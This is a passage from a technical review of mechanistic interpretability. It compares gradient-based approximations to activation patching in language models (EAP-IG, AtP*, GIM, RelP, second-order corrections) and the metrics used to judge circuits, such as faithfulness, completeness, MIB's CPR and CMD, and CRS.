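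Marks and colleagues reduce the cost by moving all the features at one site together, for example all those in one layer's MLP output. They still need a separate series of passes for each site, so the cost grows with the depth of the model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, go further with EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts and let the whole model respond to each blend. With $z$ for the clean embeddings and $z'$ for the corrupted ones, the score of an edge is

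$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{clean} - u_{corr}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\, \mathrm{LD}\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Five steps take five forward and five backward passes, regardless of how many edges the model has. But because all the components change together, each score also includes part of their joint effects and doesn't converge to the exact effect of patching that edge alone.

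Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They gave every edge outside a circuit its corrupted value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On subject-verb agreement, plain EAP failed completely until the circuit had 1,000 edges. It had missed the essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, while EAP-IG ranked that edge highly.

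On IOI, averaging gradients helped much less. Circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. So some of the lost faithfulness on this task comes from estimation errors that EAP-IG doesn't correct.

EAP-IG's better performance on the other tasks is hard to explain by its total estimation error, which was only slightly smaller than EAP's, and not on every task. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with exact patching than EAP's did, above 0.8 on each task, but its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. However, EAP-IG's first 50 or so edges overlapped more with those ranked highest by exact patching. For finding a small circuit, this overlap matters more than the order of the thousands of edges that have almost no effect.

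EAP-IG also seems to need very few steps. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on a task about choosing a later year, but results were similar for all step counts of three or more. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the ReLU example, that average gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1) \times 3 = 1.5$, which is inaccurate but large enough to keep the feature in the ranking.

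Blended inputs also make the KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is zero on an unpatched run but generally nonzero on a blend. EAP-IG can therefore handle tasks with no obvious pair of right and wrong answers.

### Changing how gradients pass through the model

Another group of corrections keeps the cost close to that of one backward pass and changes the rules of backpropagation at particular nonlinearities.

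Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues proposed AtP\* in 2024 as a variant of attribution patching meant to miss fewer important components. Attribution patching can miss a component when the attention softmax is saturated. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query, the vector that determines where it attends, hardly alters the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head entirely. Attribution patching can also miss a component whose effects cancel. The component may help the right answer through one route and hurt it through another, so a modest error on either route changes the total a lot. AtP\* corrects the softmax step and drops parts of the gradient so that opposite contributions are less likely to cancel.

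Descriptions of the softmax step differ. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes that it recomputes the attention weights exactly and estimates only the rest to first order. Zhang and Wang describe a linearised backward pass. They found no official code and tested their own version, so their result may not carry over to the original method. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, their version reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%.

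**GIM**, by Edin and colleagues, addresses a different consequence of the softmax. When a head attends to two tokens that carry the same information and a patch lowers the attention score of one, the softmax moves weight to the other and the head's output barely changes. Each token then looks unimportant, even though the head's output depends on having at least one of them. GIM removes from the softmax's backward pass the term that accounts for this compensation.

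In the same comparison on 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But in Zhang and Wang's larger comparison, which looked at the five most important heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. This is weaker evidence against GIM than it seems. Compensation does happen when one patches a single component, so a method that ignores it should often disagree with exact single-component patching. GIM is meant to produce faithful circuits, which Zhang and Wang acknowledge is a different goal. They were also comparing GIM with their own method.

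**Relevance patching.** Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions. The score otherwise has the same form:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \rho$$

Relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant. In practice, one gets $\rho$ from an ordinary backward pass in which certain quantities count as constants:

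- A GELU neuron multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. RelP holds that factor fixed, so the slope is the neuron's output divided by its input instead of the local derivative.
- A normalisation layer divides by the spread of its input. Its output stays almost the same if the whole input doubles, so the ordinary gradient ignores any change along the input's own direction. Holding the divisor fixed restores that part.
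- Some newer models multiply two signals together. Ordinary gradients credit each signal with the full product, so the credits add up to twice the output. RelP halves them.

RelP's rules would not fix the ReLU example. For a ReLU unit, output divided by input equals the ordinary gradient, so RelP also gives the feature a score of zero. The slopes also don't depend on the patched value. The case for RelP is therefore mainly empirical, and it is strong on IOI. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 prompt pairs in which the two names swap roles, and correlated each method's estimates with the results of exact patching. The table shows the correlations for four of their eight models, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it.

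| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was no better than guessing, while RelP nearly matched exact patching using the same two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP's gains for attention outputs were mostly small, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly worse than attribution patching. The experiments didn't use the available rule for attention, which holds the attention weights fixed. RelP was still well short of exact patching in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, so it is unclear how well the method scales.

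Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried RelP on features. They repeated Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement experiment on Pythia-70M with the same SAEs, using 300 examples to find circuits and 100 others to test them. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful when the researchers removed the error terms of the attention and MLP layers. Researchers have since adapted RelP to CLTs.

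### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang return to the Taylor expansion behind attribution patching and keep one more term. With $\delta = a' - a$ for the change that the patch makes,

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching uses only the first-order term, $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. The Hessian-vector correction adds the second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The remaining error then shrinks with the cube of the patch's size instead of its square.

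The full Hessian would be far too large to store, but the formula uses only the product $H\delta$. To get it, one computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and runs a second backward pass from the result. For one component, this takes about three times as long as a single backward pass.

The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the patched component. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function takes less compute to obtain, but Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than this local value and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, which is worse than not correcting.

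**A warning sign.** The same quantities give a reliability score for each estimate, where $\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M \cdot \delta$ is the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

$\tilde{R}$ is the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate. If it is near 0, the estimate is probably good. If it is near 1, as in the $f^2$ example, the missing term is about as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with $\tilde{R}$ above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

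Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component with attribution patching, then correcting only those with a high $\tilde{R}$. But $\tilde{R}$ contains the term that the correction adds, so computing it already provides the one-step correction. This makes $\tilde{R}$ more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly or correct with a more compute-intensive method.

**Several smaller steps.** The one-step correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the path into $K$ equal steps and measures the gradient and curvature afresh at each point $a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\delta$:

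$$\hat{\Delta}_{ms} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \nabla M(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta \right]$$

For a smooth metric, the error bound is proportional to $1/K^2$, so doubling the number of steps $K$ divides it by four. In the ReLU example, five steps give 1.8. The curvature terms are all zero there, so the whole improvement comes from measuring new gradients along the path, as with integrated gradients.

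The main results are for attention heads and use the log probability of the correct next token as the metric. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
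| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. The name swap moves the heads' activations so far that the curvature at the starting point poorly approximates the curvature along the rest of the path. Five steps brought the error slightly below that of attribution patching.

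Five correction steps and ten steps of integrated gradients need the same number of backward passes. With passes matched this way, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference in seven of nine comparisons, and their method was better in the other two. In Pythia-410M, integrated gradients did no better with 35 steps (18.5%) than with ten, although both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. Errors of around 40% on the factual prompts are also hard to explain by step size alone, so something besides curvature along the path may be contributing.

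Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small belongs to the known IOI circuit, and its true effect of 0.765 was the seventh largest of all 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, which would leave it out of a circuit of 26 heads. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head to 12th place. But the correction did not bring the order of all the heads closer to the exact order. The rank correlation was 0.568 before and 0.567 after, so much smaller errors don't necessarily produce a much better ranking.

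**Cost with many components.** Zhang and Wang describe getting every component's correction from one joint product, by stacking all the changes into a single long vector. This keeps the cost low, but the piece that belongs to component $i$ is then

$$\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes the curvature it shares with every other component $j$. The formula for an isolated effect needs only the term with $j = i$, and separating that out generally takes a product for each component.

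Correcting the estimate is slow, and for fine-grained components it can take longer than exact patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed corrections for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On IOI, the five-step correction of 256 neurons took about 169 seconds per layer. Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds, because a GPU can process many ordinary forward passes together.

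### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

The same researchers therefore use exact patching to estimate the errors. On a single prompt, many components tend to have errors of the same sign, so a small sample can reveal a shift that improves the rest. Their method, GUIDED-AP, has a budget of 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Run attribution patching and sort the neurons by the absolute value of their scores.
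2. Divide the sorted list into eight equal groups, choose eight neurons at random from each, and patch these 64 exactly.
3. Take the median difference between their exact effects and their estimates.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores, and use the exact values for everything measured.
5. Add the median difference to the estimate of every remaining neuron.

In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the highest-scoring neurons. The random sample matters because the highest-scoring neurons had atypical errors. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from those neurons instead, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

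The benefit for finding circuits is smaller than it looks from these numbers. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the unmeasured neurons doesn't change their order unless they are ranked by absolute value. And both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task. In two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects of attention heads over 50 prompts and used each head's average error to correct its average score on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had mostly measured heads on prompts where the heads' scores were large, and the errors there differed from the errors elsewhere. Where the correction helped, they estimate that it saves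 as much computation as the initial measurements required after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

They haven't tested either version on sparse features, which they suggest as a next step.

### Feature scores may need less correction

Most of these tests involve heads, neurons or whole layer outputs. Zhang and Wang also ran a small test on SAE features, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They took SAEs with 24,576 features for the residual stream at layers 5 and 9, measured the exact effect of patching about 2,500 features per layer, and compared these effects with the estimates.

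| Layer | Correlation of first-order scores with exact patching | Reduction in average error from the one-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9999 | 81.5% |
| 9 | 0.9996 | 85.5% |

The correction removed most of the error, which was already small. The correlations were so high before correction that the ranking needed little improvement, at least among the features with large effects, which dominate a correlation.

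Feature scores are probably so accurate for two reasons. First, patching one feature usually changes only a small part of the activation, and making a change ten times smaller makes its first-order effect ten times smaller but its second-order effect a hundred times smaller. Patching a whole residual stream vector is a larger change, and in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a correlation of just 0.753 for these vectors. Second, a feature's activation value comes after the dictionary's own nonlinearity, so the estimate doesn't have to pass through it. Avoiding a nonlinearity can reduce the error considerably. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched before their activation function and 4% for those patched after it.

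The test covers only two layers of one small model, one site in each layer, 50 prompts and one task. It leaves out the early layers, where Marks and colleagues found that first-order scores underestimate feature effects and Kharlapenko and colleagues found poorer agreement with exact patching. More layers of nonlinear computation lie between those features and the output, so the estimates have more room for error. There are no comparable results here for CLT features, and accurate scores for single features do not show what happens when several change together.

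### When the next layer selects different features

Scores for edges between features have an additional problem. An edge score predicts how a change to one feature alters the activation value of another in a later layer, but a small change upstream can also alter which features are active under the later dictionary's activation rule.

Li studied this in TopK SAEs. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every feature, and the SAE keeps the $k$ largest positive pre-activations as activation values and sets everything else to zero. A feature just below the cutoff has an activation of zero, but a slight increase in its pre-activation can make its activation jump to a value near the cutoff. An ordinary edge score holds the original selection fixed, so it predicts no change for that feature.

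Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its pre-activation must move, with all the others held still, before the selection changes. Writing $p_j$ for the pre-activation of feature $j$ and $\theta_k$ for the $k$th largest pre-activation,

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1},\, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ is selected} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k,\, 0) & \text{if } j \text{ is not selected} \end{cases}$$

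Selected features have positive margins and the others have negative ones. The usual attribution graph and Li's alternative, the margin graph, begin with the same first-order prediction $\widehat{\Delta p}$ of how the pre-activations will change. They turn it into activation values differently:

$$\hat{z}^{\,\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p} \qquad\qquad \hat{z}^{\,\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

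$P$ sets the predicted change to zero for every feature that wasn't selected before the intervention. The margin graph instead updates all pre-activations and reapplies the selection rule.

Suppose an SAE keeps the two features with the highest pre-activations, and four candidates have pre-activations of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. The second feature has a margin of 0.1 and the third −0.1. An intervention is expected to change the four pre-activations by −0.1, −0.3, +0.2 and 0. The standard graph keeps the original selection and predicts activations of 4.9, 2.7, 0 and 0. The margin graph selects again from the updated pre-activations of 4.9, 2.7, 3.1 and 1, and predicts activations of 4.9, 0, 3.1 and 0. It therefore predicts that the third feature's activation will rise by 3.1, although its pre-activation rises by only 0.2.

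Such changes are common. Li set single features to zero at 512 positions of ordinary text and recomputed the next layer's features exactly. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, the set of selected features changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the total change in activation values.

For the pair at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error of the predicted change fell from 0.739 with the standard graph to 0.121 with the margin graph, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The margin graph's remaining error comes from curvature in the model between the two layers. Averaging gradients along the path and then selecting again reduced this error much further, but required several derivative computations for each intervention.

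The problem depends heavily on the type of dictionary and the strength of the intervention. In a pair of ordinary ReLU SAEs, where features rise gradually from zero, the standard graph's error was 0.075, and selecting again lowered it to 0.022. Reducing a feature by a tenth instead of removing it also left little error in the TopK pairs. Li didn't measure SAEs with the JumpReLU rule, which many CLTs also use. JumpReLU features jump from zero to a threshold, so they could have a similar problem.

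Predicting the results of interventions with the margin graph was slower than running the model. On a data-centre GPU, predicting 48 interventions at one position took 10.3 milliseconds, while recomputing them exactly took 2.9 milliseconds.

The margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph but predicted the model's output worse. Li inserted each graph's predicted activation values into Pythia-70M at layer 4, kept the SAE's error term at its original value, and ran the rest of the model. Li then compared the resulting change in the logit difference on a subject-verb agreement task with the intervention's real effect. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no effect at all.

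The error term explains this. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction moves farther than the model's activation, typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as far in the public TopK pairs. In the actual model, the error term changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but holding it fixed leaves the excess in place. Much of the switch between features is therefore a change in how the SAE represents the activation, with little change in the activation itself.

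This error mainly affects the edges of a feature circuit. A feature's own score estimates its effect on the logits through the original model, which doesn't involve the next dictionary's selection rule. An edge score does depend on that rule, so a missing edge to a feature near the cutoff is weak evidence that the two features are unconnected.

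## How the quality of a ranking is measured

Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a good circuit, so researchers judge a ranking mainly by the circuits it produces.

### From a ranking to a curve

A ranking that does best with 50 components may do worst with 500, so a comparison at one size can mislead. The usual solution is to test a series of nested circuits:

1. Rank all components by score.
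2. Let the top $k$ compute as usual, and give every other component its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Record the model's average performance on prompts that played no part in the scoring.
4. Repeat for many values of $k$ and plot performance against $k$.

A better ranking makes the curve rise earlier. Some studies report only the size at which a circuit first passes a threshold. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses the same cutoff.

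Cunningham and colleagues plotted an early curve of this kind for features in their IOI experiment on Pythia-410M. They ranked the features at layer 11 by running ACDC on 50 prompts, patched the top $k$, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the predictions for the sentence with the changed name. They repeated this with principal components and with a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty.

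The sparse features needed fewer patches than the principal components or the dictionary without the penalty, but the KL divergence didn't fall to zero because patching features leaves the error term at its original value. Dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstruct activations less accurately and levelled off at a higher divergence, so a dictionary can look better at small $k$ and worse at large $k$. A second plot replaced the number of features with the size of the change to the residual stream, to check that larger edits didn't explain the sparse features' advantage. The sparse features did better on that measure too.

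This experiment changes only the top $k$ features, so it shows how few features one must change to change the answer. Most later studies patch everything except the top $k$, which shows how few features are enough to keep the answer. The second test is much harder for a small circuit to pass, because nearly all of the model then takes corrupted values.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Write $m(M)$ for the full model's average logit difference, $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every component is patched, and $m(C)$ for its value when only the circuit $C$ computes as usual. Faithfulness is the share of the gap that the circuit recovers:

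$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit matches the full model, $m(M)$, and 0 when the circuit does no better than patching everything, $m(\varnothing)$. The meaning of values in between depends on the corrupted prompt. If that prompt swaps the two names, $m(M)$ might be 3 and $m(\varnothing)$ might be −3. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 then has a faithfulness of 0.5, even though it doesn't prefer either name. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, $m(\varnothing)$ is close to 0 and the same circuit has a faithfulness of about 0.

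An average can also hide large errors on single prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the hand-found IOI circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's own logit difference is close to zero. The order of the arithmetic matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score.

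A circuit can also have high faithfulness while leaving out redundant components. Suppose two heads can each copy the right name, and the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. A circuit with only one of the heads has a faithfulness of 1, although it omits half of the mechanism.

Completeness tests for this by patching the circuit and leaving everything else alone. With $M \setminus C$ for the model without the circuit,

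$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Lower completeness is better, despite the name. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. In the example with two heads, patching the head in the circuit leaves the other head to do the copying, so completeness is 1, the worst possible result. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports one minus completeness and calls it necessity, so that higher is better.

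A circuit can have a good completeness score without explaining the task, because patching a component that the model needs for nearly everything would also destroy performance. Even with a good score, removing components may affect the circuit and the full model differently. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from both. Hanna and colleagues point out that such tests take a lot of computation and that nobody knows which sets of components to remove. They also expect that many different circuits can reach a given faithfulness, but few can be both faithful and complete.

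Random circuits are a useful control for both measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and all 75 outperform every random set. This test is easy to pass, because a small random set of edges will rarely contain a working path from the names to the output. Removing random sets is a more informative control. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, reports a median IOI accuracy of 0.52 after removing the circuit's edges and 0.98 after removing the same number of random edges. The damage therefore depends on which edges are removed, not just how many.

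### KL divergence at the last token

Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence compares the predictions for every word $v$ in the vocabulary, usually at the last token of the prompt:

$$D_{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_v p_M(v)\,\log \frac{p_M(v)}{p_C(v)}$$

Here $p_M$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities from the full model and the circuit. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit.

KL divergence and the logit difference can disagree in both directions. For example, suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.5, John 0.1 and one other word 0.4, while the circuit gives them 0.25, 0.05 and 0.7. Mary is five times as likely as John in both cases, so the logit difference is unchanged and faithfulness is 1. The KL divergence is 0.19, because the circuit has lost some of the information that a name should come next. Whether this loss should count against the circuit depends on whether predicting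 a name is part of the task.

Suppose the model gives Mary 0.11 and John 0.10, the circuit gives them 0.10 and 0.11, and all other probabilities agree. The KL divergence is only 0.001, but the circuit gives the wrong name, John, the higher probability. In a related test, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that circuits did not reliably reproduce the full model's errors, even when the removed components were set to constants chosen to minimise the KL divergence.

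### Overlap with a known circuit

If researchers already have a trusted circuit, they can check how much of it a ranking recovers. A common measure is the number of components that two circuits $A$ and $B$ share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Measuring the overlap between circuits treats all components as equally important, although one missing edge can disable a circuit. Hanna and colleagues tested how well overlap predicts faithfulness by running each task's circuit on other tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for node overlap), but mostly because circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and very similar ones succeed. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals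 task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this difference.

Because hand-found circuits are imperfect references, researchers can instead train a model to implement a circuit chosen in advance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, did this for IOI and measured how often a ranking puts a true edge above a false one. A random ranking would be expected to score 0.5. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, although on GPT-2 small it gave the most faithful IOI circuits of any method they tested. Mueller and colleagues suspect that its results were uneven partly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a single reference circuit.

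### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Before 2025, most studies used their own tasks, corrupted prompts and circuit sizes, which made their results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardize these choices. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for locating a particular concept inside a model, such as the carried digit in a sum.

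The circuit track uses four models, GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, on four kinds of task:

- IOI, with 40,000 generated prompts
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, in an easy and a hard set

Each model is tested only on tasks that suit it, which leaves twelve combinations of model and task. GPT-2 small, for example, is tested only on IOI. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit circuits for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test data.

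MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model. It counts size in edges so that circuits made of different units can be compared. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one entry of a node's output vector counts as the corresponding fraction of them. This puts circuits made of whole nodes at a disadvantage, because each node adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

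The benchmark summarises the resulting curve with two numbers. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model,

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and lower is better. MIB approximates these areas by joining the ten measured points with straight lines.

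If faithfulness always stays between 0 and 1, CPR and CMD sum to 1 and rank methods the same way. Their rankings can differ when a circuit outperforms the full model, so its faithfulness exceeds 1. This can happen on IOI if the circuit leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures because researchers were using faithfulness for two purposes. CPR is suited to finding components that help with the task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance.

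MIB's original units don't include sparse features. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to MLP neurons and to SAE features of the MLP outputs in Llama-3.1 8B. They scored each feature separately at each token and ranked the SAE's error term as a separate item. They also added four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks.

### What CPR rewards

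Overshoot, or faithfulness above 1, raises CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can offset low faithfulness at others. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half of the size range and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. In September 2026, the leading entry on MIB's leaderboard had an average CPR of 5.6, far above the 1 of a perfect match. Overshoot is acceptable if the goal is to find helpful components, but such a score is weak evidence of how closely the circuits match the model.

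The other flaw, which CMD shares, is the linear size axis. MIB takes most of its measurements at small sizes, but calculates the area on a scale where the step from 50% to 100% of the model counts 500 times as much as the step from 0.1% to 0.2%. The table shows how much each size contributes to CPR, and how much it would contribute if the average used the logarithm of size.

| Circuit sizes | Weight on a linear scale | Weight on a logarithmic scale |
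|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (four sizes) | 1.4% | 39% |
| 2% to 20% (four sizes) | 34% | 41% |
| 50% and 100% | 65% | 20% |

A random ordering benefits from this. Its faithfulness is typically near 0 when the circuit includes half of the model and must reach 1 when it includes everything. The straight line between these two points adds $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$ to the area, so Arora and colleagues note that a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25. This fits the CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues measured for random circuits. With logarithmic weights, the same curve would score about 0.09.

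The small sizes are the ones that matter for a fixed budget of features. In Chen and colleagues' CLT experiments, 100 feature occurrences are about 2% of those active on an average prompt. But on a linear axis, all of MIB's sizes up to 2% contribute just 3.4% of the score.

### Compactness and the circuit recognition score

Two replacements from 2026 put circuit size on a logarithmic scale and limit the credit for overshoot. Arora and colleagues proposed compactness. At each size, they count the share of prompt pairs on which the circuit gives the clean prompt's answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Compactness averages it over the logarithm of size:

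$$\text{compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\,\frac{\mathrm{IIA}(k_i) + \mathrm{IIA}(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

Accuracy on a prompt can't exceed 1, so a large logit difference on one prompt can't offset a failure on another. But it doesn't reflect how close a circuit came to the correct answer. A circuit that raises the logit difference from −3 to −0.1 scores 0 on that prompt, while one that raises it to 0.1 scores 1.

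Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, proposed the circuit recognition score (CRS), which keeps the logit difference but caps the curve at 1. For any quality curve $h$,

$$\mathrm{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1,\ h(k_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes around $k_j$ on a logarithmic scale. They borrowed the principle from search engines and drug screening, where a method should place good candidates near the top of a long list.

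A comparison of two rankings of attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement shows how much the choice of summary matters. One ranking recovers much of the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other has a faithfulness of zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, and then overshoots.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early ranking | Late ranking |
|---|---|---|
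| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The reversal comes from the weights. Suppose the late ranking scores 0 at the four sizes up to 1% and 1 at the other six. On the linear scale, those four sizes carry only 1.4% of the total weight, so its CPR would be about 0.985, and a little overshoot at the larger sizes could raise that to 1.01. On the logarithmic scale, they carry 39%. Its CRS would be 0.61, close to the actual 0.59, and the cap prevents overshoot at larger sizes from making up the difference. For someone looking for a small circuit, CRS gives the more useful order here.

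The cap in CRS removes the reward for overshoot but doesn't penalize it, so a circuit with twice the model's logit difference scores as well as one that matches it exactly. The score also depends on the smallest circuit size tested, since adding sizes below 0.1% would shift even more weight to tiny circuits. It therefore makes sense to report CRS with CMD, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do in their appendix.

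### Kill and net

A faithful circuit can perform the task, but the full model may not depend on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this dependence with a score they call kill:

$$\mathrm{Kill}(k) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C_k)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Kill is one minus completeness, calculated for the top $k$ components. A kill of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate. Backup components lower the score, so a circuit with just the three name movers of GPT-2 small would have a kill of roughly 0.05.

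A high kill can also come from damaging something the model needs for many tasks. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer alone eliminates performance on every task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried. A ranking with that layer at the top would get a nearly perfect kill on IOI without identifying anything specific to IOI. They therefore leave MLP layers out of this test, and subtract the damage that the same circuit does to a set $T$ of other tasks:

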